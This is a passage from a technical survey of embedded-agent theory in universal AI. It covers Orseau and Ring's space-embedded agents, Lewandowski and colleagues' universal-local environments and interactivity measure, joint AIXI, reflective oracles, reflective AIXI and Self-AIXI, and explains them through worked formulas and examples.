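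V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, π′ₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) Σ ρ(o, πₜ₊₁ | h a π′ₜ₊₁) [ γₜ u(h⁺) + V(πₜ₊₁, h⁺) ].

The first sum runs over the agent's possible outputs, and the second runs over the environment's possible responses. The symbol h⁺ stands for the history h with this whole step added. The limits t̃ and l̃ do not appear because Orseau and Ring set them aside at this stage.

AIXI's formula lacked the last term, which gives the value of the future under the policy the environment has returned, even if that policy is damaged. Suppose the magnet acts at the third of the ten steps, and a scrambled program would earn 0.1 per step on average. If all steps count equally, going past the magnet earns 3 in the first three steps and 0.7 in the other seven, for a total of 3.7. Taking the detour earns 9, so it ranks first under this formula.

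#### Doing without actions and observations

The formula still has separate symbols for actions and observations, but they are redundant because the environment can read and write every bit of the agent's memory. For example, the environment can give a thermostat a reading of 18° by writing the reading's five bits directly into πₜ₊₁. The thermostat can switch on the heater by setting a bit in its own memory to 1, because the heater's wiring is part of the environment and responds to that bit. An action is therefore part of what the agent writes in the shared memory, and an observation is part of what the environment writes there.

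Orseau and Ring drop both symbols. They write π′ₜ for the contents of the memory after the agent's turn and πₜ₊₁ for the contents after the environment's turn:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) [ γₜ u(h⁺) + V(πₜ₊₁, h⁺) ].

The history h has become a list of memory contents, alternately as the agent left them and as the environment left them.

A space-embedded agent can, in principle, predict changes to itself. It might foresee that engineers, who are part of its environment, will give it new sensors next month or replace its code with a faster version. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXI-tl and the Gödel Machine cannot make such predictions. A designer could let outsiders submit new code to a Gödel Machine along with a proof that it is better, but the machine would still accept only changes it had checked. This would not cover physical changes that happen without a proof, such as those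 caused by a magnet.

Exposing the agent's code to the environment also means that no agent can do well in every environment. For each reinforcement-learning agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. This would be impossible if the agent ran on a separate machine, because the environment could not distinguish between two agents that always took the same actions. A best agent can still exist, since the definition only requires the highest average over all environments, weighted by their probabilities.

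Part of the agent remains outside the environment, where a separate machine computes πₜ(π′ₜ) instantly and passes the result to it. The code need not be computable, so even AIXI could be a space-embedded agent.

### The environment takes over the computation

In the real world, an agent cannot have more computing power or memory than its environment offers. Orseau and Ring therefore make the agent's reference machine part of the environment. They distinguish this from running the agent and the environment side by side on one computer, as many video games do with the game world and the program that controls an opponent. Nothing that happens in such a game world can damage that program. Orseau and Ring's agent is instead like a program running on one of the working computers that Minecraft players have built out of the game's own blocks. Such a program runs only as fast as the blocks change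 state, and an explosion that destroys the blocks ends it.

They reach its value equation from the last formula in three moves.

1. They replace πₜ(π′ₜ), the probability that the outside machine produces π′ₜ, with ρ′(π′ₜ | hπₜ), the probability that the environment does so when it starts from a memory that contains πₜ. The agent's policy is no longer a function that something else evaluates. It is now a string of bits, and what follows from it depends on the environment.

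2. The environment is now responsible for both halves of the step, so they multiply the two probabilities together. The product, ρ″(π′ₜπₜ₊₁ | hπₜ), is the probability that the memory goes through π′ₜ and then πₜ₊₁.

3. They treat the two halves as a single step with a single result, call the result πₜ, and write ρ for ρ″.

For the thermostat, the first half of a step might be the chip's calculation and the second half everything else that happens. Suppose the room is cold and the battery is weak, so the chip has a 90% chance of working out in time that the heater should be on. If it does, the next reading will be 19°, and if not, 18°. In each step, somebody also has a 20% chance of replacing the software. The merged step then has three possible results: the original software with a reading of 19° (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), the original software with a reading of 18° (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), and different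 software (0.20). Battery failure and interference with the software are now both events that determine what the memory contains next.

The equation that results is

V(π₁:ₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁:ₜ₋₁) [ γₜ u(π₁:ₜ) + V(π₁:ₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ of the agent's memory at step t. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- π₁:ₜ₋₁ is the list of the memory's contents from step 1 to step t − 1, and π₁:ₜ is the same list with step t added. This list is now the whole history.
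- ρ(πₜ | π₁:ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces πₜ next. It depends on the whole list because earlier contents can be evidence about things that the present contents do not show, such as how worn the battery is.
- u(π₁:ₜ), γₜ and V(π₁:ₜ) are still the utility, the weight of step t and the value of everything after it, but u and V now apply to lists of memory contents.

V no longer takes the policy as a separate input, because the policy is the last item on the list. Earlier formulas allowed the policy itself to be random. Here all the probabilities belong to ρ, so an agent that needs to toss a coin, as in the memory example, must use a source of randomness in its environment.

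To continue the thermostat example, let the weight of the step be 1/2. The utility is 1 if the memory shows a reading of at least 19° and 0 otherwise, and the new software keeps no readings. Suppose that the later steps are worth 0.4 after the first result, 0.3 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The value is then

0.72 × (1/2 + 0.4) + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.692.

A program that needed less computation might finish in time more often on the weak battery. Its value would be higher for that reason alone, although the equation has no term for speed.

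### Why the time limit disappears and the length limit stays

The new equation needs neither the time limit t̃ nor default values for an agent that exceeds it. If the chip is slow or the battery is weak, the memory contains a half-finished calculation at the end of the step, and the environment continues from there. The amount of computation can also vary between steps, from a million operations to ten if the chip overheats, or none if somebody unplugs it. ρ covers all of this, including any effect the agent's actions have on its hardware.

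The length limit is still necessary at the start. Before the first step nobody knows anything about the environment, and Orseau and Ring point out that the best initial program might then be infinitely long. A longer program could always include preparations for one more possible situation. They therefore define the optimal agent as

π* = arg max V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l̃ bits.

With a limit of 1,000 bits, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ possible programs. That is far too many to search, but the number is finite, so at least one program has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit, l̃, as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use for the agent's first program. Hibbard, who argues that the universe is finite, notes that the definition would not need the limit in a finite environment.

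Here l̃ limits the length of only the initial policy, π₁, unlike the self-modifying agent's memory limit. From the second step on, the environment determines the policy's length. An agent that starts with 1,000 bits may copy itself onto a large disk and grow to a billion bits, or lose half its bits in a fire.

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau phrased the definition as a question. Given a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic environment, which initial setting of its bits leads to the best expected future, according to some measure of utility? Actions, observations and a processor don't appear in the question because all three are part of the environment.

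### A tape and a pattern of cells

Orseau and Ring describe such an environment in two ways. The first is as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which belongs to the agent. This environment is the only machine in the model, whereas Hutter's model of AIXI had two. It uses the agent's tape in the same way as its other working tapes, and the heads on different tapes need not move in step. The agent's tape initially contains π₁. Depending on its rule table, the machine might run those bits as a program, use them as data or overwrite them at once. Adding a second agent only requires another tape.

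The second picture is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every time step, all the cells change together according to the same rule. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns never change, such as a square block of four live cells, because each of them has three live neighbours. Others move, such as the glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels one cell diagonally every four steps.

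In Orseau and Ring's example, the agent starts as a square of cells with √l̃ cells on each side. The designer chooses the state of each cell in the square, and the cells outside may be in any state. The same rule updates every cell, inside the square and outside, so no separate machine could do the agent's thinking. Some part of the agent is its "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps a particular pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders that arrive from outside can destroy the heart.

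Suppose the heart is the block of four. If l̃ is 4, the heart fills the square and has no protection. If l̃ is 400, the square measures 20 by 20 and has room for defences. The eater, a pattern of seven live cells, can absorb a glider and return to its original shape, but only if the glider arrives on the right path. A ring of eaters would therefore stop some gliders and miss others. A much larger agent might detect an approaching glider and build a defence in time. Orseau and Ring expect that, if l̃ is large enough, survival may require sophisticated learning and intelligent reactions, but they do not construct a pattern that does this.

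The Game of Life is deterministic, so the probabilities in ρ come from ignorance about the cells outside the square. The best initial pattern is the one that does best on average over the possible surroundings.

Orseau and Ring describe the pattern with the highest value as the one whose heart survives for the largest expected number of steps. With unequal weights, these can be different patterns. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that is certain to last two steps scores 0.75. A heart with an even chance of lasting ten steps or none scores just under 0.5, although it lasts five steps on average. The choice of the weights γ can therefore change which agent is best.

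The agent itself doesn't have to contain γ or u. Orseau and Ring use these two functions to assign a value to each initial pattern, and the pattern with the highest value is optimal however it works inside. The 2011 survival agent's program contained its utility function and used it to calculate the value of each action, but the best Game of Life pattern may contain neither function. A ring of eaters, for example, protects the heart without calculating the heart's value.

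The meaning of πₜ also changes after the first steps. At the start, π₁ is the agent, and its edge is the edge of the square. Once the cells begin to interact, live cells spread out of the square and gliders enter it, so the agent's edge may soon blur or disappear. The heart might drift away from its original cells and still be intact. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest thinking of the later πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function depends on. If utility depended on the number of live cells in the whole grid, πₜ would have to cover all of it, but the designer would still choose only the l̃ cells of the initial square.

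## The embedded agent with a boundary and finite memory

The agent that Lewandowski and colleagues defined in December 2025 has a definite boundary, unlike Orseau and Ring's pattern in the Game of Life. The environment still stores and computes the agent, but everything that enters the agent passes through a fixed set of input cells. The agent's memory is finite, and the environment can always hold more than the agent can. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a setting in which an agent of any size does best if it never stops learning.

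### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed, a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented the idea behind this work, the big world hypothesis, in a talk in March 2023. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Demski and Garrabrant had already made a similar point about Emmy, who cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about the larger world that contains her.

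A small agent may need to keep learning even if the world never changes. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices. Prices follow one pattern in one season and another in the other, and the two patterns never change. A large agent can stop learning once it knows both patterns, but an agent with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns.

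Kumar, Marklund and colleagues therefore seek the highest average reward over unlimited time, subject to a limit on computation per time step. They leave the kind of limit open, but usually assume a fixed number of arithmetic operations on one processor. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) limits memory instead, so the agent's internal state may hold at most c units of information about its history. The paper also sets two criteria for a simulated big world. First, extra capacity should always improve performance substantially, for example by cutting the lowest achievable error to a tenth when capacity grows tenfold. Second, the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

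In both papers the theorist chooses a cap and imposes it on the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps can be ad hoc. The cap on information is also hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and any cap restricts the gains from making the agent larger. Lewandowski and colleagues look for a limit that follows from the agent being part of its world.

### A world of identical cells

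Lewandowski and colleagues call their world a universal-local environment. It is a grid of infinitely many cells, only finitely many of which are non-blank at any time. It is universal because it can simulate any algorithm, and therefore any agent a computer could run. It is local because each cell's next state depends on a finite neighbourhood, according to a rule that is the same for every cell. The rule is deterministic, although they say a version with several possible next states would also work.

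The Game of Life is an environment of this kind, since it can simulate a universal Turing machine and applies the same eight-neighbour rule to every cell. A cell's state two steps ahead also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, for a total of 24 surrounding cells. Its state ten steps ahead depends on 440. A change ten cells away therefore takes at least ten steps to affect the cell.

Orseau and Ring's value equation does not require the environment to follow a local rule, so their ρ can describe an environment in which a distant event rewrites every bit of the agent's memory in a single step. Under a local rule, influences have to cross the cells in between, so a theorist can draw a boundary around the agent and list everything that crosses it.

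Lewandowski and colleagues mention Life only to show that universal-local environments exist. They do not suggest programming an agent in it.

### A boundary around the agent

The agent is an embedded automaton made of input cells, output cells and internal cells. A function π gives the output from the input and the internal state, and a function u gives the next internal state. Both functions describe what the environment's rule does to those cells. If the agent is a neural network, the internal cells hold its parameters, u is its learning rule and π is its policy. For this agent, π is again a rule for choosing actions and no longer the whole content of the memory.

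Suppose the internal cells form a 20-by-20 square in Life. Their next state depends only on those 400 cells and the ring of 84 cells around them. If the input cells are exactly those 84, nothing outside can affect the interior without first appearing as an input. The boundary result requires that, for some number of steps k, the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the interior within k steps. In this example, k = 1. With k = 2, the ring is two cells thick and contains 176 cells, and the automaton takes one step for every two steps of the environment.

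Under this condition, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state of the world depends only on its present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only part of that state. The input and internal cells together determine the next internal state, so u and π describe the agent completely. The rest of the grid follows its own fixed rule, which depends partly on the output cells, and the agent sees only the input cells. The proof also assumes that the output cells depend only on the input and internal cells. In the example, the 76 cells just inside the edge of the square meet that requirement.

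This restores the loop of actions and observations that Orseau and Ring had removed, but it doesn't protect the agent. A glider that enters the square counts as an input, and any damage it does to the program inside counts as a change of internal state. The function u is the rule of Life applied to 400 cells, not the learning rule a designer had in mind, and it applies to a broken program in the same way as to a working one. Likewise, the magnet that scrambles a robot's program would count as an observation followed by an update.

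The result holds for any finite patch of cells that meets the condition, including a blank one, so a theorist cannot use it to identify which patch is an agent. A moving pattern, such as a glider, soon leaves the cells that defined it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) describes embedded agents as lacking a crisp boundary with their environment. In a universal-local environment, one can always draw a crisp boundary, but there are many places to draw it.

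Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can often treat a pre-processing step, such as the software that cleans up a camera image, as part of either the agent or the environment. The optimal value function depends on this choice, and the guarantees they can prove for the same learning problem may depend on it too. Researchers also disagree about whether a theory of intelligence needs a boundary at all.

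### What finite memory rules out

An automaton with finitely many internal cells has finitely many internal states. For example, ten two-state cells, like those in Life, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the input stays constant, the automaton must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it cannot produce a pattern with a longer period. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that for every embedded automaton there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise.

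An agent with finite memory can be modelled as a finite automaton, which cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string has a closing bracket for every opening one, because the number of open brackets may exceed any count it can store. The environment has unlimited room and can generate any sequence that a program can generate. A larger agent can count further, but its memory is still finite, so it can never match the environment.

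Because the environment computes the agent, the agent has two further limits. An automaton needs some minimum number of cells, so it cannot read or write at the finest scale of its environment. It may also need several environment steps for each step of its own, and the environment keeps changing during those steps.

These limits apply to the agent's internal memory, but an agent can also store things outside itself. The head of a Turing machine, for example, has a finite table of rules, yet it can check whether the brackets in a string of any length match by marking off pairs on the tape. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents of several sizes used features of the environment as external memory. It also proves that such features reduce the number of observations needed to represent a history. Finite internal memory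 therefore limits what an agent can hold at one moment, but in a suitable environment the agent may compute much more than it could with its internal cells alone.

### Interactivity

A finite memory doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to keep learning. The thermostat with 1,000 bits may have all the memory its room requires. Lewandowski and colleagues supply the reason by proposing a goal called interactivity, which they define with Kolmogorov complexity, K. The agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

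I = K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour when given all the past behaviour. The environment itself serves as the universal machine that runs these programs.

Suppose the behaviour is one bit per step and T is 1,000. An agent that always outputs 0 has an interactivity near zero because its future is simple. An agent that outputs coin tosses also scores near zero, because its future has a complexity of about 1,000 bits and knowing the past doesn't reduce it. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

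Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behaviour. They call this a thesis because it is speculative. One difficulty is that an automaton can have high interactivity without adapting to anything. For example, an automaton could store 1,000 coin tosses and output them in a loop. After the first round, its future is still complex, but a very short program can copy it from the past. Its interactivity is therefore close to 1,000 bits, nearly as much as its memory allows.

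The first theorem relates interactivity to capacity, C, which is roughly the amount of information the automaton can hold. For a long enough horizon, the highest interactivity that an automaton of capacity C can reach satisfies

αC − O(1) < max I ≤ C + O(1),

where α is a fraction below 1 and each O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The argument for the upper bound is that a description of the automaton is enough to reproduce its behaviour, so K(future) cannot be much more than C, and interactivity cannot be more than K(future). For the lower bound, Lewandowski and colleagues sketch an automaton that devotes a fraction α of its capacity to simulating a smaller automaton and the rest to storing its history. It searches through every possible future of T steps and chooses the next output that leads to the best score.

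The upper bound needs a condition that is missing from the theorem. The behaviour includes inputs, which come from the environment and can be far more complex than the agent. If an agent with one bit of memory hears the same recording of 1,000 coin tosses over and over, the formula gives it an interactivity of nearly 1,000 bits. The argument works for an agent that observes only its own outputs, which is the case Lewandowski and colleagues test.

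### Why the agent must keep learning

K is uncomputable in general, and even for a finite automaton, where an exhaustive search would find it, the search takes more resources than the automaton has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore replace complexity with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. They compare a frozen copy of the predictor with a copy that goes on learning, and define agent-relative interactivity as

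Σ [ (error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)² ],

summed over the next T steps.

For a simplified example, let each action be a single number and let the predictor store one guess about the next action, at present 0. The learning copy moves its guess halfway towards each action it sees. Over three steps, the scores are as follows:

| Next three actions | Squared errors, frozen copy | Squared errors, learning copy | Interactivity |
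|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 | 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 | 27 |
| 4, −4, 4 | 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 | 16 + 36 + 25 = 77 | −29 |

The agent gains by doing something new that its predictor can learn. The gain doesn't last, because after three 4s the guess has reached 3.5, and three more 4s would add only about 0.4. The agent has to change its behaviour again to keep scoring.

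The second theorem shows that an agent that seeks to maximise this quantity is limited by its finite capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. These two claims match the criteria that Kumar and colleagues set for a big world in 2024. The proof of the first claim adapts the argument about capacity. The proof of the second considers the predictor and the policy separately. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the score is exactly 0. If the policy stops changing, the actions follow a fixed rule, and the predictor could settle on a fixed prediction that leaves nothing to gain.

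The part about the predictor follows from the definition alone, so it also holds for an agent on a separate machine. The part about the policy is weaker, because the proof shows only that the predictor could settle. A fixed policy might be too complicated for a small predictor to learn completely, and the learning copy could then keep its advantage.

### The experiment

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on an agent whose only observation is its own previous action. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, the policy, turns one action into the next, and a rescaling step keeps the numbers in a bounded range. A linear predictor estimates a weighted sum of all the actions to come. Each time step has four stages:

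1. The policy generates a trial sequence of ten future actions.
2. A frozen copy and a learning copy of the predictor run through the sequence, and the program records their errors.
3. The program adjusts the policy slightly to increase the frozen copy's errors relative to the learning copy's.
4. The adjusted policy produces the real next action, and the real predictor learns from it.

They compared two kinds of policy network, each with at most four layers. A ReLU network sets negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets it represent functions with bends. A deep linear network skips this step.

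The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed and its actions showed no predictable structure, while the deep linear network sustained its interactivity. The linear network's actions formed a wave whose shape kept changing, so a fixed linear predictor could follow it for a short stretch, but only one that kept learning could follow it throughout. Wider linear networks scored slightly better and deeper ones much better, though the deeper networks' scores also oscillated more.

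Depth helps a linear network even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the benefit to faster learning. With more layers, training can change the network's overall function more quickly, so depth increases the network's capacity to change.

They are cautious about interpreting the failure of the ReLU networks. To adjust a four-layer policy over ten future actions, the program has to calculate through the equivalent of 40 layers, and training at that depth can become unstable. They think this instability could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network. Their graphs include error bars, but they did not test for statistical significance.

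The networks in this experiment ran on an ordinary computer cluster, not inside a cellular automaton. Nothing the agent did could damage its program or slow it down, and the experimenters chose each network's width and depth. Lewandowski and colleagues still describe the agent as implicitly constrained, because its score depends on the predictor's parameters, which it does not observe. But that constraint would affect any agent with this goal, whether or not the environment computes the agent. The experiment is good evidence that interactivity is a demanding test of continual learning and that a network's design can matter more than its size, but it provides almost no evidence about embedding.

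An earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues used a cellular automaton only as the thing to be predicted. It was Rule 110, a universal automaton in which each cell in a row depends on itself and its two neighbours. A neural network outside the automaton saw 16 of the row's 32 cells and predicted their values up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error.

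### The implicit limit and explicit caps

The implicit limit applies to every embedded agent, whatever its size, and nobody has to choose a number for it. For the same reason, we can't learn much about a particular agent from it. Some behaviour is always out of the agent's reach, but the agent may not need that behaviour for its task. In the electricity example, the large agent and the small one could both be embedded in the same infinite world, and only the small one would have to keep relearning. An explicit cap distinguishes the two cases, because a theorist can compare the cap with the memory that the two price patterns require.

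An explicit cap also lets researchers study how an agent should divide its resources. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) gives an embedded agent separate limits on sensing, computing and acting, and counts its memory updates and learning against a computing budget. These limits can vary over time, and the agent can control them. In Lewandowski and colleagues' definition, the set of internal cells is fixed, so if an agent took over neighboring cells as extra memory, those cells would still count as part of the environment.

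## Universal agents that predict their own actions but keep unlimited computation

Lewandowski and colleagues gave up AIXI's unlimited memory to put an agent inside its world. Other researchers, including Hutter, have tried to keep AIXI's unlimited computation and put only the agent's actions inside the world. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, but still calculate each choice on a machine that the environment cannot slow down or damage.

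### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI considers only environments that are programs, but it isn't a program itself, because no program can complete its infinite sum. Hutter expected that a computer could at least approximate AIXI and eventually settle on the right action. A problem is limit-computable if a program can output a sequence of guesses that converges on the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close each guess is.

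Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a program estimating those values may keep changing which action it ranks higher and never settle on either. They also proved that a version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best is limit-computable.

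AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) give the example of two copies of AIXI playing a game that neither can model accurately. They consider this a basic failure of AIXI as a description of real agents, which cannot be more powerful than the environment they are part of.

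AIXI can predict an ordinary computable environment because it treats its own actions as inputs and never has to predict them. An agent that treats its actions as events in the world needs a hypothesis that explains them too. The usual proof that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth requires the true hypothesis to have some positive weight from the start, but it has none if AIXI's own choices are part of what AIXI must predict.

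### Joint AIXI

The simplest fix is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions. Hutter suggested this in 2003 as a question for later work. Researchers at MIRI assumed it would fail and developed other methods, but according to Wyeth and Hutter, nobody analysed it in detail until they did in 2025. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI can learn about its environment from its own actions. Suppose a thermostat considers two hypotheses equally probable: either its software and heater both work, or a power surge has damaged both. Working software switches the heater on in a cold room 90% of the time, and damaged software does so 30% of the time. If the thermostat switches the heater on, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If it leaves the heater off, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%. Standard AIXI would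 keep the probability at 50% in both cases until it saw the next reading.

Joint AIXI also uses this evidence when it compares actions, so it assigns a higher probability to having a working heater when it considers "on" than when it considers "off". This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory considers only an action's effects.

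#### An environment that echoes each action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in an environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward.

Standard AIXI is certain to learn this rule. If the copying program has a weight of 1/1,000, the probability AIXI assigns to an unbroken series of correct echoes never falls below 1/1,000. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is less than 1/1,000, AIXI can give the correct echo a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, however long it runs.

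Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. The copying rule gives no probabilities for the actions, so it is not a complete hypothesis about the history. Any hypothesis that includes the rule must also predict the actions, and it loses weight to hypotheses that predict them better. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem on sequence prediction to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability of an unbroken series of correct echoes falls to 0. On that sequence, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of the copying rule, although a person would notice it within a few steps.

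No program could generate these harmful action sequences. They are adversarial, meaning that Wyeth and Hutter allow any sequence and consider the worst.

#### Normalisation

Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. If the predictor gives 0.60 to the symbol 1 and 0.02 to the symbol 0, and the other 0.38 belongs to programs that produce nothing more, the normalised probability of 1 is 0.60/0.62, or about 97%.

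Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the probability of the correct next observation converges to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the history never ends. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. The echo environment is deterministic, so the result covers it. The unnormalised predictor's lasting uncertainty is therefore about whether any symbol will come next, not which one.

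Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely for environments with chance events, but the question is open. AIXI learns quickly, but they have not proved that joint AIXI does. The positive result also covers only the observations that follow actions the agent takes, so joint AIXI might still be wrong about what would follow an action it never tries.

Nobody has proved that Joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments, or that it fails to, and this is the largest gap. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions to earn reward, and it may never produce an adversarial sequence.

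The environment does not limit joint AIXI's computation, which still sums over infinitely many programs at every step. Like AIXI, joint AIXI also plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step, so it too would walk past the magnet that scrambles its program.

### Reflective oracles

Another repair changes the hypotheses so that they include the agent. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device from computability theory that answers a certain kind of question in one step, including questions that no program can answer.

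*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a game of matching pennies to explain why a reflective oracle is needed. The players are two programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever, so neither makes a move. An oracle that could tell whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because it could not in general predict programs that themselves use the oracle.

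A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use it. It works as follows:

1. A program submits a description of a machine M and a fraction p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself use the oracle.
2. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes. If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

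The third rule resolves a version of the liar paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin, and the machine then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time.

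A program can use the oracle to estimate any machine's probabilities without running the machine. It first checks whether the probability is greater than 1/2, then compares it with 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so twenty queries narrow it to about one millionth.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the oracle that also handles machines that sometimes run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats the probability of 1 as some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7 and assigns the rest to 0. The two probabilities then add up to 1, so the missing probability that caused trouble for joint AIXI disappears.

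### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the machines that can use a reflective oracle. To show that the agent itself belongs to this class, theorists have to describe it as a machine that can use the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's method for choosing between two actions needs only one question. Suppose action 0 has an expected utility of 0.8 and action 1 has 0.6. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

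(0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4,

and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. If the two utilities were equal, the machine's probability would be exactly 1/2, and the oracle could give either answer. Both actions would then be optimal, so ties no longer prevent the agent from settling on one. With more than two actions, the agent compares each with the best so far.

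Reflective AIXI needs only the oracle and ordinary computation, so the machines it considers include itself. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when such agents play a game whose structure they know, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, with randomness from the oracle's answers.

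Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players who must learn each other's strategies. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Beliefs built with a reflective oracle meet this condition for every strategy that a machine with the oracle can follow. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues make the agent explore by occasionally picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acting for a while as though it were true.

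Many different oracles satisfy the rules, but the first proof that one exists gave no way to construct it. Wyeth and colleagues credit *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with proving that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that a person can stop at any time to get an answer. The answers improve as the algorithm runs, but there is no guarantee of how good they are at a given moment. Exact AIXI, which reflective AIXI was meant to fix, has no such algorithm and is therefore harder to compute.

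The environment doesn't limit how much reflective AIXI computes either, because the oracle answers at once, however hard the question. Wyeth and Hutter regard this unlimited computation as a serious weakness, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat chances to improve itself. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine the agent inside a cellular automaton, but the automaton's rule also uses the oracle. This gives the environment as much computing power as the agent, whereas Orseau and Ring limited the agent to the computing power of its environment. No pattern of cells in an automaton with an ordinary rule, such as the Game of Life, could be reflective AIXI.

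Wyeth and colleagues point out that the agent can still learn about a world that does not use the oracle, since ordinary worlds are among its hypotheses. They find it harder to justify assuming that separate players all share one oracle. A shared oracle is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself and its environment.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, had a different reason for designing an agent that predicts itself. AIXI searches through all its possible futures before each action, then discards the results and searches again after the next observation. Many practical learning programs keep some of their search results by training a model to predict the actions a search would choose. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that relies entirely on such a model.

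It has two separate sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. Let ξ be its prediction of observations and ζ its prediction of its own actions. Without the discount on later rewards, the value of an action a after a history h is

Q(h, a) = Σₒ ξ(o | ha) [ r + V(ζ, hao) ],

and Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula has the value of the best possible play in place of V(ζ, hao), which is the value of acting as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore looks for the best action only at the present step. That action may be better than the one ζ predicted, and it becomes new evidence about the agent's policy. As ζ takes account of the improvement, the agent can improve on its new predictions.

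Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two.

#### The two assumptions
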